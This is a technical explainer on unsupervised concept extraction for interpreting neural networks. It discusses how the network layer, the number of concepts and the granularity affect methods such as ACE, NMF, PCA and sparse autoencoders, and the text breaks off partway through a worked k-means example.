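# Choosing the layer, number of concepts and granularity in unsupervised concept extraction

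## What unsupervised concept extraction does and which settings it needs

Unsupervised concept extraction methods find the patterns that a trained neural network uses internally, without a list of patterns fixed beforehand. They are part of interpretability research, which studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Applied to a classifier that recognises dogs, an extraction method might return one group of image patches showing fur and another showing grass. Researchers use these methods mainly on image classifiers and language models, often to check whether a model has learned something it should not have. Every method requires the analyst to choose where in the network to look, how many patterns to extract and how finely to divide them. Different choices can produce different patterns from the same network.

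### Layers, activations and concepts

A neural network processes its input in a sequence of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer produces for an input or for part of one, such as an image patch or a word. In a classifier, the penultimate layer is the one just before the final linear layer, which computes the class scores.

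*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) explains that a single coordinate of an activation usually mixes several features that a person would keep apart, so extraction methods look for patterns across many coordinates at once. From here on, a concept is a cluster, direction or subspace of activations that an extraction method returns, whether or not people can name it. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) reserves the word for notions that natural language can describe, which would exclude much of what these methods return.

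The older approach starts from a concept the user has named. In Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), a user who wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras first collects pictures of striped things. The user trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on these pictures from its activations on random pictures, and takes the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the "striped" direction. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which moving the activation slightly in that direction raises the network's zebra score. Because any random set of pictures also yields a direction, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and reject concepts whose TCAV scores do not differ significantly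 from 0.5.

TCAV can only test concepts that a user thinks to propose. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) therefore extracts concepts automatically instead of asking the user to list them. It found one that a TCAV user might not have thought to test. For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Of 50 training images inspected, 48 contained a jersey.

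*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference as whether the concept is the task's input or its output. It also cites evidence that extraction helps little when the analyst already knows the concept. In an evaluation on 113 text-classification tasks, classifiers built on extracted concepts did no better than classifiers built directly on the activations. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) notes that a person has to name each extracted concept afterwards, and that the same concept may highlight the body of a guitar in one picture and the fretboard in the next.

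### One factorisation, four constraints

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main extraction methods are versions of a single problem. Run n inputs through the network up to the chosen layer and stack their activations as the rows of a matrix A, which has n rows and p columns if the layer produces p numbers. Then look for two matrices whose product comes close to A:

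A ≈ UVᵀ

V has k columns, one per concept, and each column is a vector of length p, like an activation. V is called the dictionary, the full set of concept vectors extracted at the layer. U has n rows and k columns. Its entry in row i and column j is a coefficient that measures how strongly concept j is present in activation i. The method searches for the U and V that minimise ‖A − UVᵀ‖², the sum of squared differences between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The analyst chooses the number of concepts, k.

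The analyst also chooses what each row of A represents. A row may be a whole image or a piece cut out of one. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) uses each position in a convolutional layer's spatial grid as a row, so one image supplies many rows. For language models that generate text, a row is usually one token, which is a word or part of a word.

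Without further constraints, the problem has infinitely many equally good solutions, because one can rescale or mix the concept vectors and adjust the coefficients to keep their product the same. Each method adds a constraint that narrows down the solutions. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) write in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that the methods "only differ in their constraints".

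In **K-means**, each row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so every activation belongs to exactly one concept. Each concept vector is the centre of its cluster. The rebuilt activations stay close to real ones because each is the average of a group of them, but an image patch that shows both fur and grass has to be assigned to one or the other.

**Principal component analysis (PCA)** requires the concept vectors to have length one and be at right angles to each other (VᵀV = I). No other choice of k vectors gives a smaller reconstruction error. But PCA finds directions in which the activations vary, so it can miss anything that doesn't vary. For example, if every picture of a dog shows the head, the head contributes nothing to the variance. PCA's reconstructions can also contain negative values at layers whose activations are never negative.

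**Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF)** allows no negative numbers in U or V. Concepts can therefore add together but not cancel, which favours concepts that behave like parts of a whole. Akash and colleagues call NMF the common formulation for image classifiers. It requires non-negative activations, which many image networks have because they use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. For other networks, there are variants such as semi-NMF, which keeps the coefficients non-negative but allows negative numbers in the concept vectors.

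**Sparse autoencoders** compute the coefficients with a small trained network, U = ψ(A), and allow only a few of them to be nonzero for any one activation. There are two usual ways to enforce this limit. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models (2023)* adds to the reconstruction error a penalty proportional to the summed size of the coefficients. TopK instead keeps a set number of the largest coefficients and zeroes the rest. A sparse autoencoder therefore has two settings, the size of the dictionary and the number of concepts active at once (or the strength of the penalty that controls this number). The dictionary can deliberately be made larger than p, because a whole body of text may involve a vast number of concepts while any one sentence involves few.

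Fel and colleagues compared the first three methods on the penultimate layer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, averaging over ten classes. PCA had the lowest relative reconstruction error at 0.54, followed by NMF at 0.57 and k-means at 0.66. K-means left 95% of the coefficients at zero, NMF 44% and PCA none. They also measured stability, meaning how similar the concepts remain when the data sample or the random seed changes, by repeatedly extracting concepts from different subsets of the data. K-means scored 0.08, NMF 0.14 and PCA 0.38, where lower is more stable. They concluded that NMF strikes the best balance, which is reasonable if all the criteria matter about equally, but an analyst who cares most about stability would pick k-means.

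Sparse autoencoders have a different advantage, which is that they can handle hundreds of millions of activations because they train in batches with standard deep learning tools, as *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) points out.

### One activation by hand

Take a layer that produces only three numbers, and suppose NMF has returned a dictionary of two concepts. The first is (2, 0, 1), and the analyst, after looking at the image patches where it is strongest, calls it "stripes". The second is (0, 2, 1), which she calls "grass". A new patch, showing a zebra's leg in a meadow, has the activation (5.9, 1.9, 4.2). The best non-negative coefficients are 3 for stripes and 1 for grass:

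(5.9, 1.9, 4.2) = 3 × (2, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 2, 1) + (−0.1, −0.1, 0.2)

The two concepts together give (6, 2, 4). The last vector, about 3% as long as the activation, is the remainder that the dictionary cannot express. Zhang and colleagues include the remainder in their version of the formula because it lets an analyst measure how much an explanation leaves out, by passing the rebuilt activation through the rest of the network and comparing the prediction with the original one.

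The other constraints would give different decompositions of the same patch. K-means might place it in a cluster of striped patches centred on (6, 0, 3). The remainder would then contain all of the grass and grow to (−0.1, 1.9, 1.2), about 30% of the activation's length. PCA could not return this dictionary, because the two concept vectors are not at right angles.

Even with a constraint in place, the data may not determine which concepts are the right ones. Squires and Ravikumar give the example of a feature that takes the value u half of the time and v the other half. One account has two equally common concepts, the first always producing u and the second always producing v. Another account has a concept that is present three-quarters of the time, producing u in two cases out of three and v in the third, and a rarer concept that always produces v. Both accounts predict exactly the same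 data, but v always comes from the second concept in the first account and is equally likely to come from either concept in the second account. Real methods have a similar problem. When Fel, Lubana and colleagues retrained a sparse autoencoder on the same data with another random seed and matched the concepts in the two dictionaries as closely as they could, the average similarity between paired concepts was only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries.

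Extraction methods also score each concept's importance to a prediction, because a low reconstruction error does not show that the network uses the concept in its decisions. To compute the score, the analyst rebuilds the activation from the dictionary, varies the concept's coefficient, and records how much the network's output changes. For example, grass in photographs of St Bernard dogs may greatly help reconstruct the activations but still score low, because the classifier can recognise the breed without it.

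### ACE, step by step

Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, is a good running example because their paper reports its settings in unusual detail. ACE explains one class of an image classifier at a time. It first cuts images of that class into segments, which are patches of neighbouring, similar-looking pixels. It does this at several resolutions, with coarse segments tending to capture whole objects and finer ones parts and textures. It enlarges each segment to the network's standard input size on a grey background and runs it through the network up to the chosen layer. K-means then groups the resulting activations, and each cluster is a candidate concept. ACE discards segments far from the centre of their cluster, then discards whole clusters that look incidental to the class. Finally, it ranks the remaining concepts by their TCAV score, using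 the segments in place of the user's example pictures.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied this to 100 randomly selected classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the classifier Inception-V3 and the following settings.

| Setting | Value | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Images per class | 50, at random from the training set | Enough in their experiments; TCAV works with 10 to 20 examples per concept |
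| Segmentation algorithm | SLIC | Speed and performance, after a look at several others |
| Segments per image | 15, 50 and 80 | Three levels, for objects, parts and textures |
| Layer | mixed_8 | Best trade-off, after a look at several layers |
| Clustering method | K-means | Best results, after trials of affinity propagation and DBSCAN |
| Number of clusters | 25 | Best results |
| Segments kept per cluster | The 40 nearest the centre | None stated |
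| Clusters kept | Three rules on frequency and size | "a trade-off" |

Pruning is meant to remove clusters such as a patch of distinctive grass that fills one photograph and appears in no other. A cluster survives if its segments come from more than half of the 50 images, if it has more than 50 segments and they come from more than a quarter of the images, or if it has more than 100 segments from any number of images. These segment counts must refer to the cluster before it is cut to 40 segments, since otherwise no cluster could meet the last two conditions.

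Under these rules, ACE discards at least 86% of a class's segments before it returns any concepts. Fifty images at 145 segments each give about 7,250 segments per class, and 25 clusters of 40 hold at most 1,000. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) raise concern in *CRAFT* about the information lost at this stage, and *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD) (2023)* lists the reliance on several such heuristics among ACE's shortcomings.

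The team preferred k-means with 25 clusters because it gave "the best results", and they do not say by what measure. Affinity propagation, one of the alternatives they tried, sets the number of clusters from the data. It typically produced 30 to 70, which a second clustering step then had to merge. DBSCAN also needs no number in advance. They chose the layer mixed_8 because earlier layers are better at matching textures and later ones at matching objects, but calling it the "best trade-off" is again their own judgement. They were careful to record the alternatives they had tried, which many papers do not. Still, another analyst could defend other values, and others have used them. *ConceptExplainer (2022)*, an interactive tool built on ACE, keeps the 50 images and the three segment counts but defaults to a layer called mixed4c and to 10 clusters.

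### How good the concepts are

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's concepts on people. In an intruder test, 30 participants saw six images at a time and had to pick the one that did not belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. In a second test, participants saw four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class, and chose the concept's segments as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. When asked to describe the concept in one word, an average of 56% of participants used the most common word or a synonym.

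These results are strong evidence of coherence, meaning that the segments in a cluster look alike to people. They are weaker evidence about the settings, because every question used the same configuration (one complete set of choices of layer, method, number of concepts, recursion depth, data and seed). Participants never compared 25 clusters with 15, or mixed_8 with another layer. The lower figure for naming suggests that people can agree that a group of patches belongs together without agreeing on what it is.

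Coherence also does not guarantee that a concept helps people understand the network. Fel, Picard and colleagues showed people explanations and then asked them to predict the network's output on new images. A score of 1 meant they did as well as people who had seen no explanation. ACE scored 1.15 on telling huskies from wolves, 1.05 on classifying leaves and 0.78 on telling two species of fox apart, where the explanations seem to have made predictions worse. CRAFT, the rival method the team was presenting, beat ACE on all three tasks but also scored below 1 on the foxes.

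Ghorbani and colleagues report a further weakness. For one class, ACE returned separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces, all with similarly high importance scores. The network may represent these surfaces differently, in which case using fewer clusters would have hidden a true distinction, or 25 clusters may have been too many for that class, and the three should be one concept called "ocean". They leave the question open, and the intruder test cannot answer it, because three coherent clusters of water would pass in either case.

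The ocean example illustrates granularity, which is how coarse or fine the extracted concepts are. ACE controls granularity through the segment sizes and the number of clusters, and it uses the same settings for every class. The ACE paper suggests tuning them for each class in future work, since a natural scene may contain fewer concepts than a city street.

Most extraction methods don't cut segments or prune clusters, but they still require three choices in some form. The analyst first picks the layer, which Fel, Picard and colleagues say "will critically affect" which concepts appear. The analyst then sets the number of concepts, k, or the dictionary size for a sparse autoencoder. Finally, the analyst decides whether to leave a broad concept such as "ocean" whole or split it by running the extraction again on the images that contain it, and how many times to repeat this.

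## Choosing the layer

Most papers on concept extraction pick a deep layer, and Fel and colleagues observe that ACE and its main successors did so "without providing quantitative or theoretical justifications". The choice matters because each layer discards some information about the input and makes other information easier to extract. A concept that is distinct at one layer can be missing from another, or blended with something else there.

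### From textures to objects

In image classifiers, early layers mostly represent colours, edges and textures, and later layers represent parts and whole objects. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) extracted concepts for the class "tow truck" at all 13 convolutional layers of the classifier VGG16. The first layer had concepts for the colour brown and for lines at a certain angle. The eighth had separate concepts for wheels and asphalt, and the ninth combined them into "wheel on the road". By the last layer only two concepts remained, roughly the truck and its surroundings.

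Rocchi and colleagues saw the same order when they trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of the four stages of ResNet-50. The extracted concepts best matched human-defined concepts at the fourth stage on ImageNet, and at the third and fourth stages on a dataset of bird species. This comparison probably favours late layers, because people tend to list parts such as wings and beaks rather than edges at a particular angle.

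Deeper layers do not always work better. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) reports that, in transformers applied to images, detection of known concepts improves with depth, levels off around the middle layers and gets slightly worse at the last one. In *In Search of Meaning*, Bíla and Farkaš ran a pilot with a three-layer network for handwritten digits. Both the clusters and four predefined concepts became easier to separate towards the output, with no dip at the last layer, but the task is so simple that the result may not hold for harder ones.

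### Neural collapse

Near the output of a classifier, the differences between images of the same class fade. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named this effect neural collapse. They trained three families of image classifiers on seven datasets and continued training after the error on the training images had reached zero. Four things then happened together at the penultimate layer:

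1. The activations of each class converged on their average, the class mean. Formally, if h is an activation and μ its class mean, the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ over the training images went towards zero.
2. The class means moved to equal distances from the overall mean and as far apart in angle as possible. With C classes, the cosine between any two of them approached −1/(C − 1).
3. The weight vectors of the final linear layer lined up with the class means.
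4. The network's decision came down to picking the class with the nearest mean.

If the collapse were complete, a dog on grass and a dog on a sofa would have the same activation, and an extraction method would find no concept more specific than "dog" within that class. If the collapse is partial, the distances between classes are much larger than the distances within them, so a method that minimises squared error over many classes will use its first concepts to tell the classes apart.

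*Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) notes that real networks do not collapse exactly, although their deepest activations usually vary less within a class than those of intermediate layers. The remaining variation can be informative. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) took CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and merged the classes in pairs, so that aeroplanes and dogs, for example, shared one label. A ResNet-18 trained on the five merged labels showed the expected collapse into five clusters, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. A linear classifier trained on ten labels reconstructed from these smaller clusters reached 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test, about as good as a network trained with all ten labels. Kowal and colleagues found a natural case of this in a late layer of the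 classifier GoogLeNet, where the class "jay" had one concept for blue jays and another for other jays.

Yang and colleagues knew that each merged class had two halves, and the halves looked very different, as an aeroplane and a dog do. An analyst normally has neither advantage. A finer distinction, like the one between wavy and calm water in the ACE paper, might not be preserved as well. Yang and colleagues also clustered each merged class separately, so their result is a good reason to extract concepts from one class at a time when working at the penultimate layer.

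An analyst who wants to avoid collapse may need to move back more than a layer or two. Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, measured collapse at the hidden layers of three networks on five image datasets. Variation within classes fell steadily through the shallower layers and then levelled off, while the class means kept moving apart to the end. Most of the detail within a class had therefore gone well before the penultimate layer. The exception was CIFAR-100, the dataset with the most classes, where training produced no clear drop in within-class variation. The study used a training loss known to increase collapse, so a typical ImageNet classifier may keep more detail in its later layers than these networks did.

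All of these measurements use whole images from the training set. Methods such as ACE run pieces of images through the network. Since the network was never trained to label a patch of grass "dog", the activations for these pieces probably stay further apart than those for whole images. Other aspects of a layer may not collapse. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) builds a connectome, or map of connections, for each class at each layer, and finds that these maps become more variable within a class late in training, while the activations converge.

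Neural collapse merges things that share a label, so it cannot explain concepts that blend things from different classes. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues, 2023) describes a direction in Inception-V3 that mattered for the class "police van" and responded both to parts of vans and to the chests of dogs. Graziani and colleagues attribute this blend to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so unrelated features have to overlap. They clustered the images that activated the direction most strongly, which split it into a concept for the police lettering and one for dog fur. An analyst who finds a blended concept should therefore check whether its parts belong to the same class. If they do, an earlier layer may separate them; otherwise, it makes more sense to split the concept at the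 same layer.

### The case for the penultimate layer

Fel and colleagues give the most complete argument for extracting concepts just before the final linear layer. For the empirical part, they ran PCA, NMF and k-means on the outputs of four successive blocks of ResNet50 and measured reconstruction error, sparsity, stability and how closely the reconstructed activations resembled real ones. The results generally favoured the last block.

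The other part is a proof about importance scores. At the penultimate layer, the score of a class is y = a·w + b, where a is the activation, w the class's weights and b a constant. Replacing a with its reconstruction from k concepts v₁ to v_k, with coefficients u₁ to u_k, gives

y ≈ u₁(v₁·w) + u₂(v₂·w) + … + u_k(v_k·w) + b

Each concept contributes one term to the sum. Removing a concept changes the score by exactly that term, whichever other concepts are present.

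In the earlier example of the zebra's leg in the meadow, the coefficient is 3 for stripes, (2, 0, 1), and 1 for grass, (0, 2, 1). If the weights for "zebra" are (1, −0.5, 0.5) and b is zero, stripes contribute 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 to the zebra score and grass contributes 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5, for a total of 7. The real activation gives 7.05, and the difference comes from the remainder.

Fel and colleagues judge importance scores by three tests. In the deletion test, they remove concepts in order of importance and record how fast the class score falls. In the insertion test, they start with no concepts and add them back in order of importance. In the third, they remove random sets of concepts and check whether the change in the output matches the importance of what they removed. Because the concepts' contributions add up at the penultimate layer, ranking concepts by contribution is optimal for the first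 two tests. They prove that four existing scores, Gradient Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE, are optimal on all three. In the zebra example, Gradient Input multiplies the slope for stripes, 2.5, by the coefficient, 3, to get 7.5. Occlusion gets the same value by setting the coefficient to zero and recording the drop.

TCAV scores are based on the plain gradient, which is not one of the four. The gradient does not account for how strongly a concept is present, so it can rank a weakly present concept with a large gradient above a strongly present one that contributes more. At earlier layers, none of the scores has this guarantee, because the layers in between are nonlinear and the effect of removing one concept depends on the others. In the team's measurements on ResNet50, importance scores became more faithful towards the end of the network.

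The theorem is only about importance and holds for any dictionary, including one that makes no sense to people. For example, we could replace stripes and grass with "stripes plus grass", (2, 2, 2), and "stripes minus grass", (2, −2, 0), although nobody could point to the second in a photograph. With coefficients of 2 and 1, they rebuild the same activation, (6, 2, 4). They contribute 4 and 3 to the zebra score, again 7 in total, and the four importance scores are as optimal as before. PCA could return these two vectors, scaled to length one, because they are at right angles.

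The empirical results don't settle whether the concepts are coherent either, because none of the measures involved people looking at them. Neural collapse may explain part of the trend. If the activations of a class lie close together, a few concepts will reconstruct them well and different samples will give similar concepts, whether or not those concepts separate anything of interest. The argument for the penultimate layer is therefore strong if an analyst wants to know how much each concept contributes to a decision, but much weaker if they want concepts that are distinct and easy to recognise.

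### Why concept counts disagree

It would help to know how many concepts each layer contains. Studies that have counted them come to opposite conclusions.

In VGG16, MobileNetv3 and a transformer called MViT, Kowal and colleagues found that the number of concepts per class peaked at around 20 at 30–40% of the network's depth and fell to about two in the final layer. Their procedure takes 50 images of a class and, at each layer, cuts them into segments by grouping neighbouring positions with similar activations, so the segments differ between layers. K-means then sorts each layer's segments into 25 clusters. The procedure discards clusters below a minimum size, which also depends on the layer, and counts the rest as concepts.

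In *CytoSAE*, Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues (2025) found the most concepts in the last layer, layer 12. They trained sparse autoencoders on a vision transformer for blood cell images and counted 85 concepts at layer 2, 1,253 at layer 7, 2,936 at layer 11 and 15,161 at layer 12. They defined a concept as a dictionary entry whose average coefficient exceeds 0.001 and counted over the whole dataset of 41,906 images, which contains 18 cell types.

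Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, find a third pattern in language models. By their measure, the number of concepts is lowest at 22–33% of the model's depth, close to where Kowal and colleagues found the peak. The three researchers run each token (a word or word piece) in a model's vocabulary through the model on its own and keep only the sign, plus or minus, of each number in the activation. For every token, they find the tokens with the most similar signs and cluster them. The neighbours of "France", for instance, split into a group for its capital and a group for other countries. A group counts as a concept if its members share more signs than expected by chance.

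| Study | What counts as a concept | Limit on the count | Result by depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kowal and colleagues | A large enough cluster of image segments from one class | 25 per class and layer | About 20 at 30–40% of depth, about 2 at the end |
| Dasdelen and colleagues | A dictionary entry with an average coefficient above 0.001, over all images | 49,152 per layer | 85 at layer 2, rising to 15,161 at layer 12 |
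| Nalagatla and colleagues | A group of tokens with matching signs | None set in advance | Lowest at 22–33% of depth |

The three studies used different kinds of network, but their different definitions alone could produce much of the disagreement. In the first study, the count cannot exceed 25, so the peak of 20 may partly reflect that limit. The low count at the end also results partly from the segmentation. In the last stage of ResNet50, the average segment covers 48% of the image, which leaves room for about two segments per image and about 100 per class, too few to form many large clusters. Kowal and colleagues interpret the two final concepts as the foreground and background of a typical ImageNet photograph. Their examples support this, but the method could hardly have found as many as ten concepts at that stage.

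The blood-cell study uses a fixed threshold of 0.001, so some of the increase from 85 to 15,161 may come from larger activations rather than more patterns in the layer. Activations in transformers often grow with depth. If they were ten times larger at one layer than at another but otherwise the same, the squared reconstruction error would grow a hundredfold and the sparsity penalty only tenfold, so the same penalty setting would reduce the coefficients less. The coefficients would also be about ten times larger, and more of them would pass the threshold. Rescaling the activations to a common size first would remove this effect.

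Some studies fix the number of concepts in advance. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) gives each layer of a vision model a dictionary with eight times as many concepts as the layer has channels, so a layer with 256 channels gets 2,048 concepts and one with 2,048 channels gets 16,384. Each layer has the same capacity relative to its width, but these counts don't measure how many patterns the network uses.

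Dasdelen and colleagues also varied their other settings, which shows how much the choice of layer matters relative to them. The expansion factor is the size of the dictionary divided by the length of the activation, which is 768 here.

| Setting changed | Number of concepts |
|---|---|
| None (layer 11, expansion factor 64) | 2,936 |
| Expansion factor 16 | 1,748 |
| Expansion factor 32 | 2,170 |
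| Expansion factor 128 | 3,518 |
| Sparsity penalty ten times higher | 128 |
| Learning rate ten times lower | 2,755 |
| No ghost gradients (a technique to revive unused dictionary entries) | 2,907 |
| Layer 2 | 85 |
| Layer 7 | 1,253 |
| Layer 12 | 15,161 |

Increasing the expansion factor from 16 to 128 made the dictionary eight times larger but only doubled the number of concepts, as the share of entries that passed the threshold fell from 14% to under 4%. Raising the sparsity penalty tenfold cut the number of concepts by more than 95%. Moving from layer 11 to layer 12 multiplied the count by five, and the count at layer 12 also varied the most, with a spread of about 3,500 across three random seeds. At this threshold, the layer and the penalty therefore affected the count far more than the dictionary size did. Dictionary size made a larger difference at lower thresholds.

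The team concluded that layers 7 to 11 offer "a good balance in the number of concepts". Choosing layers by the number of concepts is a reasonable way to get a list that people can work through, but it doesn't show that layer 12 contains worse concepts. The threshold has some support at layer 11, where classifiers using only the concepts above it identified leukaemia subtypes about as well as an earlier deep learning system.

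### Layers in language models

Two studies from 2025 compared layers in language models that had been adapted to classify text. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* trains a sparse autoencoder at every layer of Pythia-1B, which sorts news articles by topic, and of GPT-J, which detects offensive tweets. It measures completeness by how often the extracted concepts alone recover the model's classification. It measures coherence by how similar the sentences that activate the same concept are, according to a separate language model.

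Completeness fell steadily towards the earlier layers, apart from a small dip in the middle of GPT-J. Coherence varied less regularly. It generally improved in the upper layers, but it also rose slightly in the earliest layers of Pythia-1B, perhaps because sentences there share particular words, and it peaked in the middle of GPT-J. Completeness dipped near those peaks, so in that part of GPT-J the layer with the most coherent concepts was not the one that best accounted for the model's decisions. Early layers may also contain more information about the class than their low completeness suggests, because the method predicts the class from the concepts with a single linear layer, which may miss information that is encoded nonlinearly.

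*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) extracts concepts from pairs of layers in BERT and RoBERTa and tests them by perturbing the activation along each concept. With layers 0 and 4, accuracy did not change meaningfully. With layers 4 and 8, it fell on two datasets but rose on a set of film reviews. Layers 8 and 12 gave the most consistent effects, and the paper chooses that pair. Like completeness, this test favours concepts that affect the final decision, so early layers were unlikely to do best.

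Results are less one-sided when researchers look for concepts they already know. Nalagatla and colleagues checked 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions and grammatical forms, in four language models, and could detect 98–100% of them at every depth. The content became more specific in later layers. For the prompt "the capital of France is", the closest tokens at 12% of the depth included "capital", "city" and "currency". At 38% they included London, Madrid and Paris, and Paris dominated only at about 75%. An analyst can therefore find out what a text is about from almost any layer, but needs a late layer to find out which answer the model is going to give.

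*The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) tests whether a concept settles at a particular layer. The direction that represents a concept rotates from layer to layer, and the paper describes a "handoff" layer where this rotation ends, somewhat past the point where the concept is easiest to separate. Extracting the direction at the handoff layer gave better results than at the earlier point in 341 of 493 trials. But the handoff layer is also deeper, and it beat other layers of similar depth in only 263 of 493 trials, which is not significantly better than chance. Using a deeper layer helped, but finding the exact layer where the direction settles added little or nothing.

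### Fitting the method and the pieces to the layer

NMF requires non-negative activations, which can rule out some layers. In ResNet50, every block ends with a ReLU, so the analyst can run NMF on each block's output and compare the results. In a transformer, the activations passed between blocks contain both positive and negative numbers, which is why Nalagatla and colleagues could work with the signs alone. There the analyst has to use semi-NMF, k-means or a sparse autoencoder. The method should be the same at every layer in a comparison, because otherwise a difference in the concepts could come from the change of layer or the change of method.

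Segment size also has to suit the layer. Each position in a convolutional layer depends only on a limited part of the image, called its receptive field, which grows with depth. ACE uses the same 145 segments per image whichever layer the analyst chooses. Together they cover the image three times over, so each takes up about 2% of it on average. Kowal and colleagues instead cut the images according to the activations at each layer, starting at the deepest layer and dividing its segments further at each earlier one. For ResNet50, the segment sizes compare as follows:

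| Stage of ResNet50 | Width of receptive field (pixels) | ACE segment (% of image) | Kowal and colleagues' segment (% of image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 99 | 2.0 | 11.9 |
| 3 | 211 | 1.9 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 435 | 2.1 | 47.9 |

With the usual input of 224 by 224 pixels, a 2% segment is about as large as a square 32 pixels wide, which is a reasonable size for the first stage. At the fourth stage, where a single position can depend on the entire image, such a segment gives the network much less information than it normally has. ACE enlarges each segment to the full input size to compensate, but a patch of fur then appears about seven times as wide as in the photograph.

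The growing segments follow the receptive field more closely, but Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that this is expected from the design. The closer match doesn't show that the resulting concepts are better. The segments also grow from 10% to 54% of the image in ViT-b, a transformer in which any position can draw on the whole image from the first layer. Some of the growth must therefore come from the procedure, which always cuts the segments of earlier layers out of those of later ones.

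The same issue arises with graphs and text. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) extracts concepts from networks that process graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. Each layer of these networks takes in neighbours one step further away. A first-layer concept showed a node with exactly two neighbours, and the second layer showed the larger shape containing that node. But a rare small structure visible at one layer disappeared at a deeper one, possibly because the larger neighbourhood obscured it. For text, *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* points out that the early layers of a language model have not yet combined the words of a sentence. Single tokens are suitable pieces at those layers, and whole sentences become suitable only at later ones.

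### The same concept at different layers

Extracting concepts at two layers produces two dictionaries, and the concepts in one may not correspond to those in the other. The layers' vectors may differ in their number of dimensions, and even when they have the same number, as in most transformers, the direction for a given concept changes between layers.

Scores can be inconsistent across layers even when the concept is fixed in advance. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports TCAV scores for the same named concepts across the layers of three image classifiers. In GoogLeNet, the score for the class "zebra" averaged 0.78 across layers for "striped" (standard deviation 0.19) and 0.46 for "dotted" (standard deviation 0.22). At layer mixed4e, all of the tested concepts, including "dotted", scored high for zebras, so an analyst using only that layer could have concluded that the network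 uses dots to recognise zebras.

He and colleagues propose to combine the vectors from all layers into one global vector for each concept and then translate it back to each layer. For "dotted", this reduced the standard deviation of the scores across layers from 0.22 to 0.02. But their training procedure penalises differences between layers, so a reduction was inevitable. The penalty would also remove real differences, such as those that arise when a network uses a texture in early layers but not in later ones.

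Another option is to leave the concepts as they are and measure how those at one layer affect those at the next. Kowal and colleagues do this with a variant of TCAV. They take the segments that belong to a later concept, shift their activations at the earlier layer in the direction of an earlier concept, and record how often this brings them closer to the centre of the later concept. If shifts towards "wheel" and "asphalt" both bring segments closer to "wheel on the road", the analyst can connect the two earlier concepts to the later one without assuming that either is the same concept as it.

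### Matching the layer to the purpose

The penultimate layer is the best place to start when explaining a classifier's decisions. The analyst should extract concepts from one class at a time and score their importance with one of the four methods that are optimal at that layer. If this yields little more than one concept for the object and one for the background, the analyst should move to an earlier layer where the parts of the object are still separate. Importance scores are less reliable there, so it is worth checking them by removing the concepts and observing the output. For language models that classify text, the evidence also points to the last few layers.

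Early or middle layers and small pieces are better for finding low-level cues, such as a colour cast that one hospital's camera leaves on its images. By the penultimate layer, the network may have merged such a cue with everything else that indicates the same diagnosis. Kowal and colleagues found fewer low-level concepts in the early layers of classifiers trained on images with altered textures or colours than in those of ordinary classifiers, probably because the former relied less on texture and colour. Later layers may discard a cue found at an early layer, so the analyst still has to test whether it affects the output.

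Tracing how a concept forms requires extracting concepts from several layers with the same method and measuring how they affect one another. Kowal and colleagues did this to investigate why ResNet50 had labelled a picture of a tricycle as a rickshaw. The wheels and handlebars matched "tricycle" concepts, but the folding hood matched "rickshaw" concepts from the second of four layers onwards, which may explain the mistake. Using four roughly evenly spaced layers took about 15 minutes per class on one graphics card, while using every layer took 36 hours. They list the lack of a rule for choosing layers as a limitation, and suggest that future work could build the full map first and then trim the concepts with the weakest links to the output.

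## What changes when more or fewer concepts are requested

After choosing a layer, the analyst chooses k, the number of concepts. With k-means and NMF, raising k by one can replace every concept the analyst has already examined and named. With PCA, raising k from 10 to 20 is somewhat like showing the same things in more detail.

### Four points on a line

Suppose a layer produces a single number, and four inputs have the activations 0, 4, 6 and 10. K-means looks for the clusters that minimise the sum of squared distances between the points and the centres of their clusters. The best solutions are:

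| k | Best clusters | Centres | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {0, 4, 6, 10} | 5 | 52 |
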